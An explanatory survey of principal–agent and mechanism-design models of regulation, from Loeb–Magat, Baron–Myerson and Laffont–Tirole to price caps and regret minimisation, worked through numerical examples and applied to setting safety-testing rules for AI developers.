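# Regulating firms that know more than the regulator: principal–agent and mechanism-design models and their use for AI developers

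## What developers know that regulators do not, and how economists model it

The economics of regulation under asymmetric information studies how a public authority should set rules for a firm that knows its own business better than the authority does. Economists worked out most of the theory between the late 1970s and the 1990s, with electricity, telephone and water companies in mind. They drew on principal–agent theory, which studies parties that depend on the choices of someone better informed, and on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules for people who hold private information. Regulators face a similar problem with the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models ("developers").

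Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and an agency must decide how many weeks of safety testing the model needs first. Longer testing is easier to justify when each week costs less in staff, computing time and delayed sales, and when the model could do more harm, for example by helping someone break into a power grid. The right length also depends on how hard the safety team works, because three weeks of serious testing may find more problems than ten half-hearted weeks. The developer can judge all three factors far better than the agency, which sees mainly what the developer shows it.

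Economists sort private knowledge by timing. The firm's type is what it already knows about itself when the agency announces its rules, which here means the cost of testing and the model's abilities. Work that a safety team did before the announcement is part of the type, because no rule can change it. Hidden effort is what the firm does afterwards out of the agency's sight. A hidden type creates adverse selection, because the firm may misdescribe itself to get easier terms. Hidden effort creates moral hazard, because the firm may slacken once it has its terms. In practice the two problems are hard to separate. If a test report contains no alarming findings, the agency cannot tell from the report alone whether the model is safe or the firm did not search hard.

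### A menu for two types

Suppose the agency knows that a week of testing costs the developer either $1 million or $2 million, but does not know which. The agency is the principal, which sets the rules, and the developer is the agent, which knows more and responds to them. The agency wants to pay for more weeks of testing than the developer would do anyway. Each further week turns up fewer problems, so the agency would like twelve extra weeks from a low-cost developer and only four from a high-cost one. The obvious rule is to ask the developer for its cost and pay exactly that, which comes to $12 million for a low-cost developer or $8 million for a high-cost one.

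A low-cost developer will then claim that its costs are high. It collects $8 million for four weeks that cost it $4 million, whereas it would make no profit by telling the truth. The agency can fix the rule by raising the payment for twelve weeks to $16 million. A low-cost developer then makes a $4 million profit from either option, and economists assume that an indifferent firm picks the option meant for it. A high-cost developer would spend $24 million on the twelve weeks and lose $8 million, so it takes the four-week option and breaks even.

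This example illustrates most of the theory's vocabulary. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that sets a firm's obligations, permissions and payments based on what it reports or does. The payments are called transfers and can go in either direction. Amador and Bagwell (2022), for example, treat a negative transfer to the firm as a tax. The two options form a menu, and the firm's choice reveals its type. The repaired menu is incentive compatible because each type does best with the option meant for it. It also satisfies the participation constraint because neither type would do better by walking away.

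The $4 million that the low-cost developer keeps is its information rent, the profit that the agency must leave it because it could have pretended to have high costs. It equals the cost advantage of $1 million a week times the four weeks that the agency buys from a high-cost developer. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, derive the same expression for a utility: the low-cost firm's rent must be at least the gap in unit cost times the output that the regulator asks of the high-cost firm. The agency could therefore save money by buying fewer weeks from the high-cost developer. David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how far it should go in their 1982 analysis of optimal menus.

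The agency in this example asked a direct question, whereas real agencies hold hearings, negotiate and send out long forms. But no procedure, however clever, can get more out of the developer than a direct question can. This follows from the revelation principle, which states that whatever a mechanism can achieve, a mechanism in which firms simply report their types truthfully can achieve as well.

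To see why, suppose the agency runs a consultation that never mentions costs. At the end, the developer files either a long safety plan or a short one, each with its own duties and payment. A low-cost developer would file the long plan and a high-cost developer the short one. Now suppose the agency instead asks only whether the developer's cost is low or high, and promises the long plan's terms for answering "low" and the short plan's terms for answering "high". A low-cost developer that lies gets the terms of the short plan, which it could have filed before but preferred not to. A high-cost developer has no reason to lie either, because it preferred the short plan. Both tell the truth, and each ends up with the same duties and payment as under the consultation. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, uses the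 same steps to prove the result for any procedure and any number of types.

Economists use the principle to search for the best procedure. They cannot compare every conceivable one, but they can look for the best among the truthful ones and then translate it back into something an agency might run, such as a menu. Leonid Hurwicz laid the groundwork by defining a mechanism in 1960 and introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, several economists extended it independently later in the decade, and Myerson then generalised it to cases with hidden effort and to cases with several stages.

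The agency still pays the same rent to get a truthful answer, because asking directly only reproduces the outcome of the other procedure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a mechanism may have worse equilibria besides the truthful one, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant would depart alone. The developer must also believe the agency's promise. If it expects the agency to cut the payment from $16 million to $12 million after hearing "low", it will answer "high".

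### From missing information to Loeb and Magat

Economists came to this framework through a dispute about how to price public utilities. A utility with an expensive network often has a low marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Setting the price equal to marginal cost is efficient because everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to supply then buys it, but the revenue may not cover the cost of the network. Coase (1970) recalled in *The Theory of Public Utility Pricing and Its Application* that the view took hold in the 1930s and 1940s that utilities should charge marginal cost anyway and the government should cover the loss.

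Ronald Coase objected in 1945 that the government would not know enough to do this well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey written for that year's economics prize, explains that to decide whether a utility deserves a subsidy, the government must know the social surplus, which is the value consumers place on the service less the cost of producing it. Prices never reveal that value in full, and marginal-cost prices reveal especially little of it. A household that pays $2 for a unit shows that the unit is worth at least $2 to it, but not whether all households together would have paid for the network. Coase argued in 1970 that the subsidy removed the later market test of whether they would, and with it a spur to forecast demand correctly. A 1946 passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) adds more broadly that a government without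 a pricing system would lack a very useful guide to what consumers want.

Coase was concerned with what consumers know. Later work turned to what the firm knows, and regulatory practice at the time gave economists good reason to make that shift. Under rate-of-return regulation, a common rule of thumb, a firm may charge more than marginal cost as long as its return on capital stays below a ceiling. Suppose a utility already at its ceiling finds a way to save $10 million a year. Its return would now exceed the ceiling, so the regulator lowers prices until customers have received the full $10 million. Had costs risen by $10 million, the regulator would have let prices rise. Managers therefore gain nothing by keeping costs down. The rule also rewards investment in unnecessary plant. If the ceiling is 8 percent and the firm can borrow at 6 percent, each extra $100 of plant brings in $2 a year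 even if nobody needs it. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified this bias towards capital in 1962. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that the approach offered no criterion for where to set the ceiling.

Loeb and Magat (1979), in *A Decentralized Method for Utility Regulation*, went to the other extreme and let the firm keep all the surplus. The utility sets its own price, and the regulator pays it a subsidy equal to the consumer surplus at that price, which is the amount customers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. The regulator needs to know the demand curve but not the firm's costs.

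For example, suppose customers buy 10 − p million units when the price is p dollars, and the firm has a fixed cost of $8 million plus $2 for each unit it makes. The sums in the table are in millions of dollars and exclude the fixed cost.

| Price | Units sold (millions) | Profit on sales | Subsidy (consumer surplus) | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| $4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
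| $2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| $1 | 9 | −9 | 40.5 | 31.5 |

Without the subsidy, the firm would charge $6, the monopoly price. With it, the firm earns most by charging $2, its marginal cost. If its marginal cost were $4, the same rule would lead it to charge $4. This is because profit plus consumer surplus, as in the last column, is the whole social surplus, so a firm that receives both earns most by making that surplus as large as possible. Economists call such a firm the residual claimant. The firm also has the right incentive to cut costs. Lowering its unit cost from $2 to $1 would raise the surplus by $8.5 million, all of which the firm would keep, so it will make the cut if doing so costs less than that.

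Under Loeb and Magat's scheme, customers gain $32 million from the low price but pay $32 million in subsidy as taxpayers, so they end up with nothing, compared with $8 million under the unregulated monopoly. Armstrong and Sappington write the regulator's aim as S + αR, where S is the surplus of consumers and taxpayers, R is the firm's rent, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the regulator places on a dollar of rent. The scheme is ideal only if α is 1 and taxes do no damage of their own. But taxes discourage useful work and investment, and Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate by the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont that in developed countries a dollar of public money costs taxpayers about $1.30. At that rate, the $32 million subsidy costs them $41.6 million. The total surplus in the example, again before the fixed cost, is then $22.4 million, less than the $24 million under an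 unregulated monopolist.

Loeb and Magat saw the distributional problem and proposed to recover the money by either auctioning the right to be the utility or imposing a lump-sum tax, which does not vary with the firm's behaviour. ISEG's lecture slides, *natural monopoly*, explain that in an auction among equally efficient firms, the winning bid rises to the total surplus less the fixed cost. That is $24 million here, so the treasury pays only for the network. In *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, a comment in the same journal issue, Sharkey (1979) thought the pure subsidy wholly unworkable but saw considerable merit in the combined scheme where the firm's net gain stays small.

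If there is only one possible supplier, the regulator needs cost information it lacks to set the lump-sum tax. A firm with a unit cost of $2 can bear a tax of up to $24 million. A firm with a unit cost of $4 generates a surplus of $18 million and has the same network to pay for, so it closes down if the tax exceeds $10 million. A regulator that cannot tell which firm it faces can charge $24 million and risk losing the service, or charge $10 million and perhaps leave a low-cost firm with $14 million of rent. Loeb and Magat solved the problem of efficient prices but left this trade-off between efficiency and rent, which is central to later theory.

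### The utility and the AI developer

The same framework can describe an AI developer once its terms have new contents.

| | Utility | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Cost of supplying a unit | Cost of safety work; risk of the model |
| Effort | Managers' work to cut costs | Thoroughness of testing, safeguards and security |
| Output | Metered units of power, water or calls | Access to a model that customers put to many uses |
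| Harm | High prices and poor service, mostly for customers | Accidents and misuse, also for people who never bought anything |
| Payment | Regulated prices, subsidies, taxes | Fines, fees and damages; permission to release |
| Exit | Closing down and abandoning the network | Withholding a model from a country; moving work abroad |

The row on harm marks the largest change of subject, because the Tirole survey expressly sets aside markets in which firms do serious damage to outsiders. Economists have nonetheless applied the same reasoning to pollution, where a company privately knows what it would cost to emit less. One general insight from that work, according to *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, is that the regulator must hold companies that claim high abatement costs to a low level of activity, since otherwise every company would make the claim. By the same logic,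 a developer that asks for light testing because testing is expensive would have to accept a smaller release.

How far such results carry over depends on assumptions that economists made largely with utilities in mind. Six of them bear directly on AI.

1. The regulator can pay. The menu for two types works because the agency can hand a company $16 million. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that real regulators rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise a firm that sells directly to consumers. An agency without money has to reward candour with something else, such as a faster decision or lighter duties.

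2. The regulator can commit. Once the developer has admitted to low costs, the agency must still pay $16 million for work that it now knows to cost $12 million. Utility regulators revise their terms at periodic reviews, and a firm that expects a revision will act on that expectation from the start.

3. The regulator knows the odds of each type. In the standard models the agency cannot see whether costs are low or high, but it does know how likely each is, and the best menu depends on that number. Engineering models have helped economists to estimate the range for telephone networks. Guo and Shmaya, in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, do without the odds altogether and look for the policy that keeps the regulator's worst-case regret smallest, where regret is the gap between what it achieves and what it could have achieved with full information.

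4. The regulator can verify the outcome. Someone has to check that the twelve weeks of testing took place and that they were serious. Where quality escapes verification, a fixed payment gives the firm a reason to save money by skimping on it.

5. The firm knows its own type. A utility in these models knows its costs from the outset. A developer may know what a week of testing costs and still be unsure what its model can do, which is one reason to test. No menu can draw out knowledge that the firm does not have.

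6. The firm cannot easily leave. The usual model gives a firm that rejects the rules nothing but closure, with a profit of zero. If either type of developer could instead earn $3 million by taking its work elsewhere, the agency would have to raise both payments by that amount, to $11 million for the four weeks and $19 million for the twelve.

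## Private costs: the Baron–Myerson model

An agency that buys less testing from high-cost developers pays less rent to low-cost ones, but it also gets less testing. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how a regulator should balance this kind of trade-off when the firm is a utility. The regulator sets the firm's price and subsidy based on the cost the firm reports, to maximize the expected weighted sum of consumers' surplus and profit. The price and subsidy must ensure that the firm doesn't make a loss and has no reason to misreport its cost.

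### Two possible costs

Armstrong and Sappington present a version with two types. The utility's cost per unit is either cL or a higher amount, cH. The regulator never sees this cost but believes it is low with probability f. Customers buy Q(p) units at price p, and the utility must serve all of them. The regulator sets a price and a transfer for each cost the utility might report. It values a dollar of the utility's rent at α, as before. It also knows the fixed cost and covers it, so the calculations omit it for now.

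A high-cost firm gets no rent, since there is no higher-cost type for it to imitate. A low-cost firm's rent is again its cost advantage times the high-cost firm's output, or (cH − cL)Q(pH) when the price for a high-cost report is pH. This rent does not depend on pL, the price for a low-cost report, so moving pL away from cost would reduce surplus without reducing the rent. The regulator therefore sets pL = cL.

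The choice of pH is harder. Suppose the regulator raises it just enough to cut sales by one unit. If the firm really has high costs, which happens with probability 1 − f, society loses pH − cH, the value of that unit to its buyer less the cost of making it. If the firm has low costs, its rent falls by cH − cL, and each dollar that moves from the firm to consumers is worth 1 − α to the regulator. The regulator should keep raising the price until the expected loss equals the expected gain:

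(1 − f)(pH − cH) = f(1 − α)(cH − cL)

Solving for the price gives

pH = cH + [f/(1 − f)](1 − α)(cH − cL).

Suppose the earlier utility, whose customers buy 10 − p million units, has a unit cost of $2 or $4 with equal odds. Suppose also that the regulator cares only about consumers, so α is 0. The formula then sets the high-cost firm's price at 4 + 1 × 1 × 2 = $6. The table compares the results of this price with those of other prices, in millions of dollars.

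| Price after a high-cost report | Low-cost firm's rent | Welfare if cost is low | Welfare if cost is high | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| $5 | 10 | 22 | 17.5 | 19.75 |
| $6 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| $7 | 6 | 26 | 13.5 | 19.75 |
| $8 | 4 | 28 | 10 | 19 |

With full information, the regulator would set the price equal to cost in both cases and leave the firm no rent, for an expected welfare of 25. When costs are hidden, expected welfare falls to 19 if the regulator keeps prices efficient, and the distortion raises it to 20.

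The policy can be written as a menu of two options. The firm can charge $2 and receive a subsidy of $8 million, or charge $6 and pay a tax of $8 million. A high-cost firm breaks even on the second option. On the first, it would lose $16 million on its sales and receive only $8 million in subsidy. A low-cost firm earns $8 million either way.

The $6 price turns away customers who would pay more than the $4 unit cost, which looks perverse once a firm has truthfully reported high costs. The regulator accepts this because the same price makes it less attractive for a low-cost firm to claim high costs. The regulator must also be able to keep to the price after hearing the report, which is harder when regulation is repeated.

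In Armstrong and Sappington's interpretation, expected welfare is the same as if the regulator could observe costs but the high cost were $6 instead of $4. Economists call the $6 the virtual cost. It rises with the probability that the firm has low costs, because the firm is then more likely to collect the rent, and it falls as the weight on profit rises. At α = 1, the virtual cost equals the actual cost and the regulator sets price equal to cost for both types, as in Loeb and Magat.

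If f rises to 3/4 in the example, the virtual cost reaches $10, a price at which nobody buys. The regulator then does best to refuse service from a high-cost firm, so that a low-cost firm gains nothing by imitating one. At even odds, a fixed cost can lead to the same decision. Consumers' surplus at a price of $6 is $8 million, so the regulator shuts out the high-cost firm if the network costs more than that. With full information, the regulator would keep the firm open as long as the network cost less than $18 million. If the network costs between $8 million and $18 million, customers of a high-cost firm therefore lose a service that is worth having.

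### A range of costs

Baron and Myerson also treat a cost that may lie anywhere in a range. Write G(c) for the probability that the cost is below c, and g(c) for the density at c, which measures how common firms with about that cost are. The best price for a firm that reports c is

p(c) = c + (1 − α)G(c)/g(c).

Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, explain the second term. When the regulator asks a firm with cost c for more output, it must pay every lower-cost firm more to keep it from overstating its cost. G(c) measures how many firms receive this extra payment, while g(c) measures how many supply the extra output. The markup is therefore large when many lower-cost firms could profit by claiming cost c and few firms actually have that cost. It is zero for the lowest-cost type because no firm has a lower cost.

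If the utility's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $2 and $4, then G(c)/g(c) is c − 2, and with α = 0 the price is 2c − 2. A firm with a cost of $2 charges $2, one with a cost of $3 charges $4, and one with a cost of $4 charges $6. Rents rise as cost falls, because each firm must earn enough that it doesn't gain by claiming a slightly higher cost. A firm with a cost of $4 earns no rent, one with a cost of $3 earns $5 million, and one with a cost of $2 earns $12 million.

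The shutdown rule also carries over. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) state that the regulator lets a type produce only if consumers' surplus at its assigned price covers the fixed cost. If the network costs $12.5 million, the cutoff in the example is a unit cost of $3.50. The regulator turns away a quarter of the possible firms, although even the highest-cost firm would create $18 million of surplus before the cost of the network.

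### When the firm hides something else

A firm does not always want to exaggerate its costs. Armstrong and Sappington describe a utility whose unit cost is low only because it built a more expensive network. The regulator can see neither cost. If the utility claims a high unit cost, it implies that its network was cheap, and the regulator will reimburse less for the network.

Suppose the low-cost firm's network costs $14 million more than the high-cost firm's. The regulator offers each type a price equal to its unit cost and reimburses the cost of that type's network. A low-cost firm that claims to be high-cost gains $2 on each of 6 million units but forgoes $14 million of reimbursement, so it ends up $2 million worse off. A high-cost firm that claims to be low-cost collects an extra $14 million but loses $2 on each of 8 million units, which also leaves it $2 million worse off. Both therefore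 tell the truth, and neither earns rent. This works whenever the gap in network costs is between $12 million and $16 million. Some AI developers may resemble the low-cost firm, if a week of testing costs them little because they first spent heavily on automated test systems. An agency could use this only if it reimbursed or credited spending on both the testing and the systems.

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988), Lewis and Sappington studied a regulator that knows the firm's costs but not the demand for its product. If each unit costs the same to make, the regulator can simply set the price at that cost and reimburse the fixed cost, without knowing demand. They found that when marginal cost rises with output, the regulator can still do as well as if it knew demand.

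For example, suppose that one more unit costs q dollars to produce when output is q million units, and that customers buy either 8 − p or 12 − p million units at a price of p dollars. The efficient price is $4 if demand is low and $6 if it is high. At those prices the firm earns $8 million or $18 million, and the regulator taxes away all of it. A low-demand firm that claims high demand may charge $6, but it then sells only 2 million units, earns $10 million and owes $18 million, so it loses $8 million. A high-demand firm that claims low demand must supply 8 million units at $4, which earns it nothing before tax, and it owes $8 million, so it also loses $8 million.

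The scheme fails when marginal cost falls with output. The efficient price is then lower when demand is high, and the regulator would have to pay a high-demand firm to accept it. A low-demand firm would lose less from the price cut because it sells less, so the payment would more than compensate it, and it would claim high demand too. Often the best the regulator can do is to set one price regardless of demand, and Lewis and Sappington conclude that it gets no benefit from what the firm knows. This pooling remains the best policy even if the regulator values the firm's profit as highly as consumers' surplus, so it is not a way to save rent. It is needed because the regulator wants the price to fall as demand rises, and the firm has no incentive to report demand truthfully under such a price schedule.

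Armstrong and Sappington add that the result for rising costs holds only if the taxes that fund subsidies do no economic damage. If they do, the right price depends on demand, and the regulator can no longer reach the full-information outcome.

### Taking away the payments

All of these menus use transfers, which few regulators can use. Amador and Bagwell study the same kind of firm as Baron and Myerson, but their regulator can only decide which prices the firm may charge. They find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. One set requires that higher costs be at least as likely as lower ones across the range, and that demand satisfy a curvature restriction. For linear, constant-elasticity and logarithmic demand, a single inequality is enough. The result doesn't depend on regulators' usual argument for price caps, that they encourage firms to cut costs, because the firm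 in this model can't change its costs.

In the two-cost example, an unregulated firm would charge $6 or $7, depending on its cost. A $4 cap makes both types charge $4 and gives consumers a surplus of $18 million, compared with $20 million under the best menu with payments and $6.25 million without regulation. The regulator learns nothing about the firm's cost. It would like a lower cap, closer to the average cost of $3, but a high-cost firm would then close. Amador and Bagwell show that this conflict is general, because the cap that would be ideal on average for the firms it constrains always bankrupts the highest-cost ones. The regulator must either loosen the cap or accept some closures, and Amador and Bagwell give cases where each is right.

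The regulator could separate the two types without payments by permitting only two prices, $3 and $9. A low-cost firm earns $7 million at either price, so it would accept $3, while a high-cost firm can make money only at $9. But consumers' surplus is $24.5 million at $3 and $0.5 million at $9, an average of $12.5 million, which is far worse than under the cap.

Wei and Zou study a regulator that, like many governments, can tax but cannot subsidise. Under certain conditions the best policy is what they call a progressive price cap. The firm pays no tax up to a benchmark price, and above it the tax rises with the price. In one of their illustrations, customers buy 1 − p units when they pay a price p, the benchmark is 0.5, and the tax per unit is half of any amount the firm charges above the benchmark. A firm that charges 0.7 pays a tax of 0.1 a unit, so customers pay 0.8 and sales fall from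 0.3 to 0.2. A high-cost firm can still operate by charging more than the benchmark, whereas a hard cap at that level would close it. The regulator can therefore set the benchmark lower than it could set a hard cap.

The regulator rewards a low-cost firm for keeping its price down by not intervening when the price is below the benchmark, which Wei and Zou describe as a weaker reward than a subsidy. They prove that leaving the monopolist unregulated is best when demand responds little to price, when high costs are common enough, or when the regulator cares little about who gets the surplus, because the tax would then prevent more trade than it preserves.

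### Why every developer would make the same report

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this framework to AI regulation, with the regulator as the designer and model providers as agents who hold private types. An AI agency that cannot use payments is in a worse position than the utility regulator. A utility that raises its price loses customers, and a low-cost firm minds the lost sales more than a high-cost firm does. That difference made the separation at $3 and $9 possible. If the agency controls only the strictness of a testing rule, there may be no such difference between firms for it to use.

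Suppose the agency asks each developer for its cost of testing and assigns a number of weeks based on the answer. The agency cannot check the answer, every developer prefers fewer weeks, and nothing else depends on the report. If truthful answers gave two types different numbers of weeks, the type with more would give the other type's answer instead. The agency can therefore get truthful answers only by assigning every type the same number of weeks. By the revelation principle, no more elaborate procedure can do better.

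The argument does not depend on how many types there are or how likely each is. It also applies to a questionnaire about a model's dangers, if a worrying answer brings only heavier duties. An agency can avoid the problem by checking reports or demanding evidence that is hard to fake. Otherwise, it has to vary something besides testing across the options, and developers must differ in how they trade that off against testing.

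### Sorting developers by delay

An agency without a budget can use the timing of release as one incentive. Suppose a unit of testing costs a developer either $1 million or $3 million, and each month of delay costs it $5 million in lost business. The agency lets the developer choose between 10 units of testing with immediate release and 4 units with a two-month wait. The table gives the developer's total cost in millions of dollars.

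| Cost of a unit of testing | 10 units, release now | 4 units, release after two months |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 14 |
| $3 million | 30 | 22 |

The low-cost developer tests more and releases at once, while the high-cost developer tests less and waits two months. Both would like less testing and less delay, but the low-cost developer would do more testing to avoid a month's delay. The six extra units of testing would cost the low-cost developer $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of a two-month delay. They would cost the high-cost developer $18 million, so it prefers to wait.

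The agency therefore needs a reasonably good estimate of what a month is worth to the developers. If both valued it at less than $3 million, both would wait, and if both valued it at more than $9 million, both would take the heavier testing. A developer in a close race with a rival may well value a month at more than $9 million.

Unlike a payment, delay also destroys value. A $10 million tax transfers money from the developer to the treasury, but a two-month wait costs the developer $10 million that nobody receives, and customers go without the model in the meantime. This waste can make the menu more expensive than a flat rule that produces the same amount of testing. If each type is equally likely, the menu produces an average of 7 units of testing and costs developers an average of $16 million, while requiring 7 units from everyone costs them $14 million.

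The agency can cut the wait to 1.2 months, the shortest that still keeps the low-cost developer from choosing the option that includes it, but the menu then only matches the flat rule. The menu does better when high-cost developers are rare. If three developers in four have low costs, the menu with the shorter wait costs $12 million on average and yields 8.5 units of testing, while a flat rule would cost $12.75 million for the same amount of testing. These figures exclude what customers lose by waiting and any benefit of the delay itself, such as giving outsiders time to examine the model or patch the systems it might attack.

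A more serious objection is that the models that are expensive to test, which get only 4 units of testing under the menu, may also be the more dangerous ones. The menu makes sense if all models are equally dangerous, but a more capable model may be both harder to test and able to do more damage. Suppose a unit of testing prevents $2 million of harm from a cheap-to-test model and $6 million from an expensive-to-test one. Net of testing costs, each unit then gains $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, so the agency would want the second model tested more.

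If all developers value the rewards equally, no menu can get a high-cost developer to do more testing than a low-cost one. Any reward that persuaded a developer with testing costs of $3 million a unit to do extra testing would also persuade a developer that could do the same testing for $1 million a unit. Lewis and Sappington met the same conflict with falling marginal costs. Here too, the agency may do best with one rule for everybody, unless it has separate evidence of risk.

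### Contracts, legal protection and the option to leave

A government can also reward developers that choose the stricter option by buying from them. Suppose it buys only from developers that complete 10 units of testing, and a contract brings a profit of $10 million. Low-cost developers will do the six extra units to get the contract and high-cost developers will not, so the contract separates the two types as the two-month wait does, but without making anyone wait. This works only if the government has a use for the model and the developer wants government work. If the government pays more than the market price to make the contract attractive, the excess is a subsidy.

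A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets a stated standard, so its value varies with the developer's risk. Suppose the high-cost developer expects to pay $25 million in damages without protection and the low-cost developer expects to pay $4 million. The agency offers protection to anyone who completes 10 units of testing and requires 4 units of everyone else. The high-cost developer takes the protection because 10 units cost it $30 million, while 4 units plus expected damages would cost $12 million + $25 million = $37 million. The low-cost developer declines because 10 units would cost it $10 million, while 4 units plus expected damages cost $4 million + $4 million = $8 million. This time the riskier model gets more testing, which a uniform reward could not achieve.

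The example shows why safe harbours are attractive, but they leave victims to bear whatever harm the tests miss and weaken the developer's reason to take precautions that the agency cannot see. Protection is also a weak reward if courts rarely award damages.

All these offers must leave the developer willing to stay. Suppose access to the country's market adds $20 million to what a developer could earn by serving only other countries. The high-cost developer will not accept a rule that costs it $22 million, and the agency has no cash to make up the difference. If the agency shortens the wait to 1.2 months, the developer's cost falls to $18 million and it stays.

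If the market were worth only $16 million, the agency would have to cut the testing as well, to 3 units, and lengthen the wait to 1.4 months to keep the low-cost developer from switching to the lighter option. Each unit of testing cut saves the high-cost developer $3 million in testing but adds $1 million in delay costs, for a net saving of $2 million.

A developer that threatens to leave is also reporting its type. If the agency relaxes the rule for any company that says it would otherwise withdraw, and cannot check the claim, every company will say so, and the pooling argument applies again. The agency does better to decide in advance how much business it is prepared to lose.

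An agency should also be slower to drive out a high-cost AI developer than the utility formula implies. When a utility closes, customers lose the service but face no further risk from it. A developer that withholds a model from one country can still release it in another, where people can use it to attack computers in the first country. That country then loses the model's benefits but keeps part of the risk.

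### Regulating without odds

A regulator that misjudges the probability of each cost type can substantially reduce expected welfare. In the two-cost example, suppose it believes that the probability of low costs is 3/4 when it is actually 1/2. It then shuts out the high-cost firm, and expected welfare is 16 instead of 20.

Mishra and Patil, in *Undominated monopoly regulation* (2024), respond by looking for policies for which no alternative does at least as well at every level of the firm's cost and better at some. They find that such policies include a minimum quantity that the firm must supply. This test rules out some policies but doesn't identify a single best one.

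Guo and Shmaya do choose one, by minimising worst-case regret. They have in mind industries where the regulator has no obvious way to assign probabilities, or where new kinds of uncertainty keep appearing, and frontier AI fits this description. Their regulator knows neither demand nor cost, only the most that any consumer would pay for a unit, written v. Regret is the surplus lost because the firm produces the wrong quantity, plus the firm's profit multiplied by 1 − α.

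Two extreme cases determine the level of the cap. Suppose every customer would pay v for a unit and the regulator caps the price at k. If production costs nothing, the firm sells to everyone at k, and regret is (1 − α)k per customer. If the firm instead has a fixed cost of k per customer, it makes no profit by operating and may stay closed, so regret is v − k, the surplus it would have created. Raising the cap increases regret in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at k = v/(2 − α). Guo and Shmaya prove that no policy does better when α is at most 1/2, however it combines taxes, subsidies and quantities.

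A regulator that cares only about consumers sets the cap at half of v. In the running example no customer would pay more than $10, so the cap is $5, and consumers' surplus is $12.5 million whether the firm's cost is $2 or $4. A regulator that was sure the cost was one of those two would set the cap at $4, raising consumers' surplus to $18 million. But if the cost turned out to be $4.50, the firm would close under that cap.

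When the regulator puts more weight on profit, the cap rises and underproduction becomes a greater concern. In Guo and Shmaya's policy, the regulator then tops up the firm's revenue on each unit towards the cap, but limits the total subsidy so that the firm does not produce too much. At α = 1, the cap equals v and the policy relies entirely on the subsidy. For a market of 10 million possible sales at up to $10 each, the limit on the total subsidy is about $21 million.

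The same reasoning gives more extreme answers for AI, because the harm from a bad release can far exceed the benefit from a good one. Suppose a model could benefit the public by up to $10 million or do net harm of up to $990 million, in proportion to the share of customers who get access. Blocking the release risks a regret of $10 million, and allowing it in full risks $990 million. Giving 1 percent of customers access minimizes the worst-case regret, at $9.9 million. If the worst net harm is $90 million instead, that share rises to 10 percent. The regulator no longer needs to know the odds of harm, but it does need an estimate of the worst case, which strongly affects how large a release it allows.

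## Private costs and unseen effort: the Laffont–Tirole model

In Baron and Myerson's model, the utility knows its unit cost but cannot change it, and the regulator never sees what the utility spends. In practice, utilities can save money by managing their crews and suppliers better, and regulators can read their accounts. David Sappington added cost-cutting effort to the theory in 1982, but considered only contracts in which the payment is a linear function of cost. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, removed that restriction. Their regulator sees the firm's final cost but cannot tell whether a high cost reflects a difficult job or too little effort by the firm's managers.

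### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

Suppose a government buys one project from a firm. The cost that appears in the accounts is

C = b − e.

The firm's type is b, the cost of the project if the manager makes no special effort, so a more efficient firm has a lower b. Effort reduces that cost by e but imposes a disutility ψ(e) on the manager, which does not appear in the accounts. The regulator observes only the final cost, C = b − e. If C is $2 million, the regulator cannot tell whether b is $2 million and the manager made no special effort, or b is $3 million and the manager saved $1 million. The regulator therefore faces both adverse selection, because b is hidden, and moral hazard, because e is hidden.

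As an example, let ψ(e) = e²/2, with all sums in millions of dollars. Saving $1 million then costs the manager the equivalent of $500,000, and at effort level e, saving another dollar takes e dollars' worth of effort. Effort is efficient at e = 1, where the last dollar saved takes a dollar's worth of effort. Suppose also that b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3, and that a dollar of public money costs society 1 + λ dollars. Laffont's estimate of $1.30 gives λ = 0.3.

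Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses whatever the firm spends, so the power of incentives, in the report's terms, is zero. The manager gains nothing by cutting costs and therefore makes no effort (e = 0). The government pays $2.5 million on average, and the firm makes no profit.

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so the power is 100 percent and every manager chooses e = 1. The least efficient firm then spends $2 million and needs another $500,000 to make up for the effort. If the government wants every type of firm to accept the contract, it must offer $2.5 million. At that price, the most efficient firm spends only $1 million and makes a profit of $1 million after subtracting the same $500,000 for effort.

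The government pays the same average amount under both contracts, but under the fixed price the firm also makes an average profit of $500,000. Laffont and Tirole's regulator counts that profit as part of social surplus, so it prefers the fixed price here. A regulator that gave profit no weight would be indifferent between the two.

### How much effort to ask for

The regulator can do better than either contract by asking for somewhat less effort from inefficient firms. To see why, compare two firms whose types differ by a small amount. The more efficient one can produce the same accounts as the other with that much less effort, and it saves ψ′(e) for each dollar of the difference, where ψ′(e) is the cost of the last unit of effort. The regulator has to leave it at least that much extra profit. Adding up these steps from the least efficient firm, which gets no rent, gives the rent of a firm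 of type b:

U(b) = the integral of ψ′(e(x)) over all types x from b up to the least efficient.

As in Baron and Myerson's model, asking more of inefficient firms raises the rent of all the more efficient ones.

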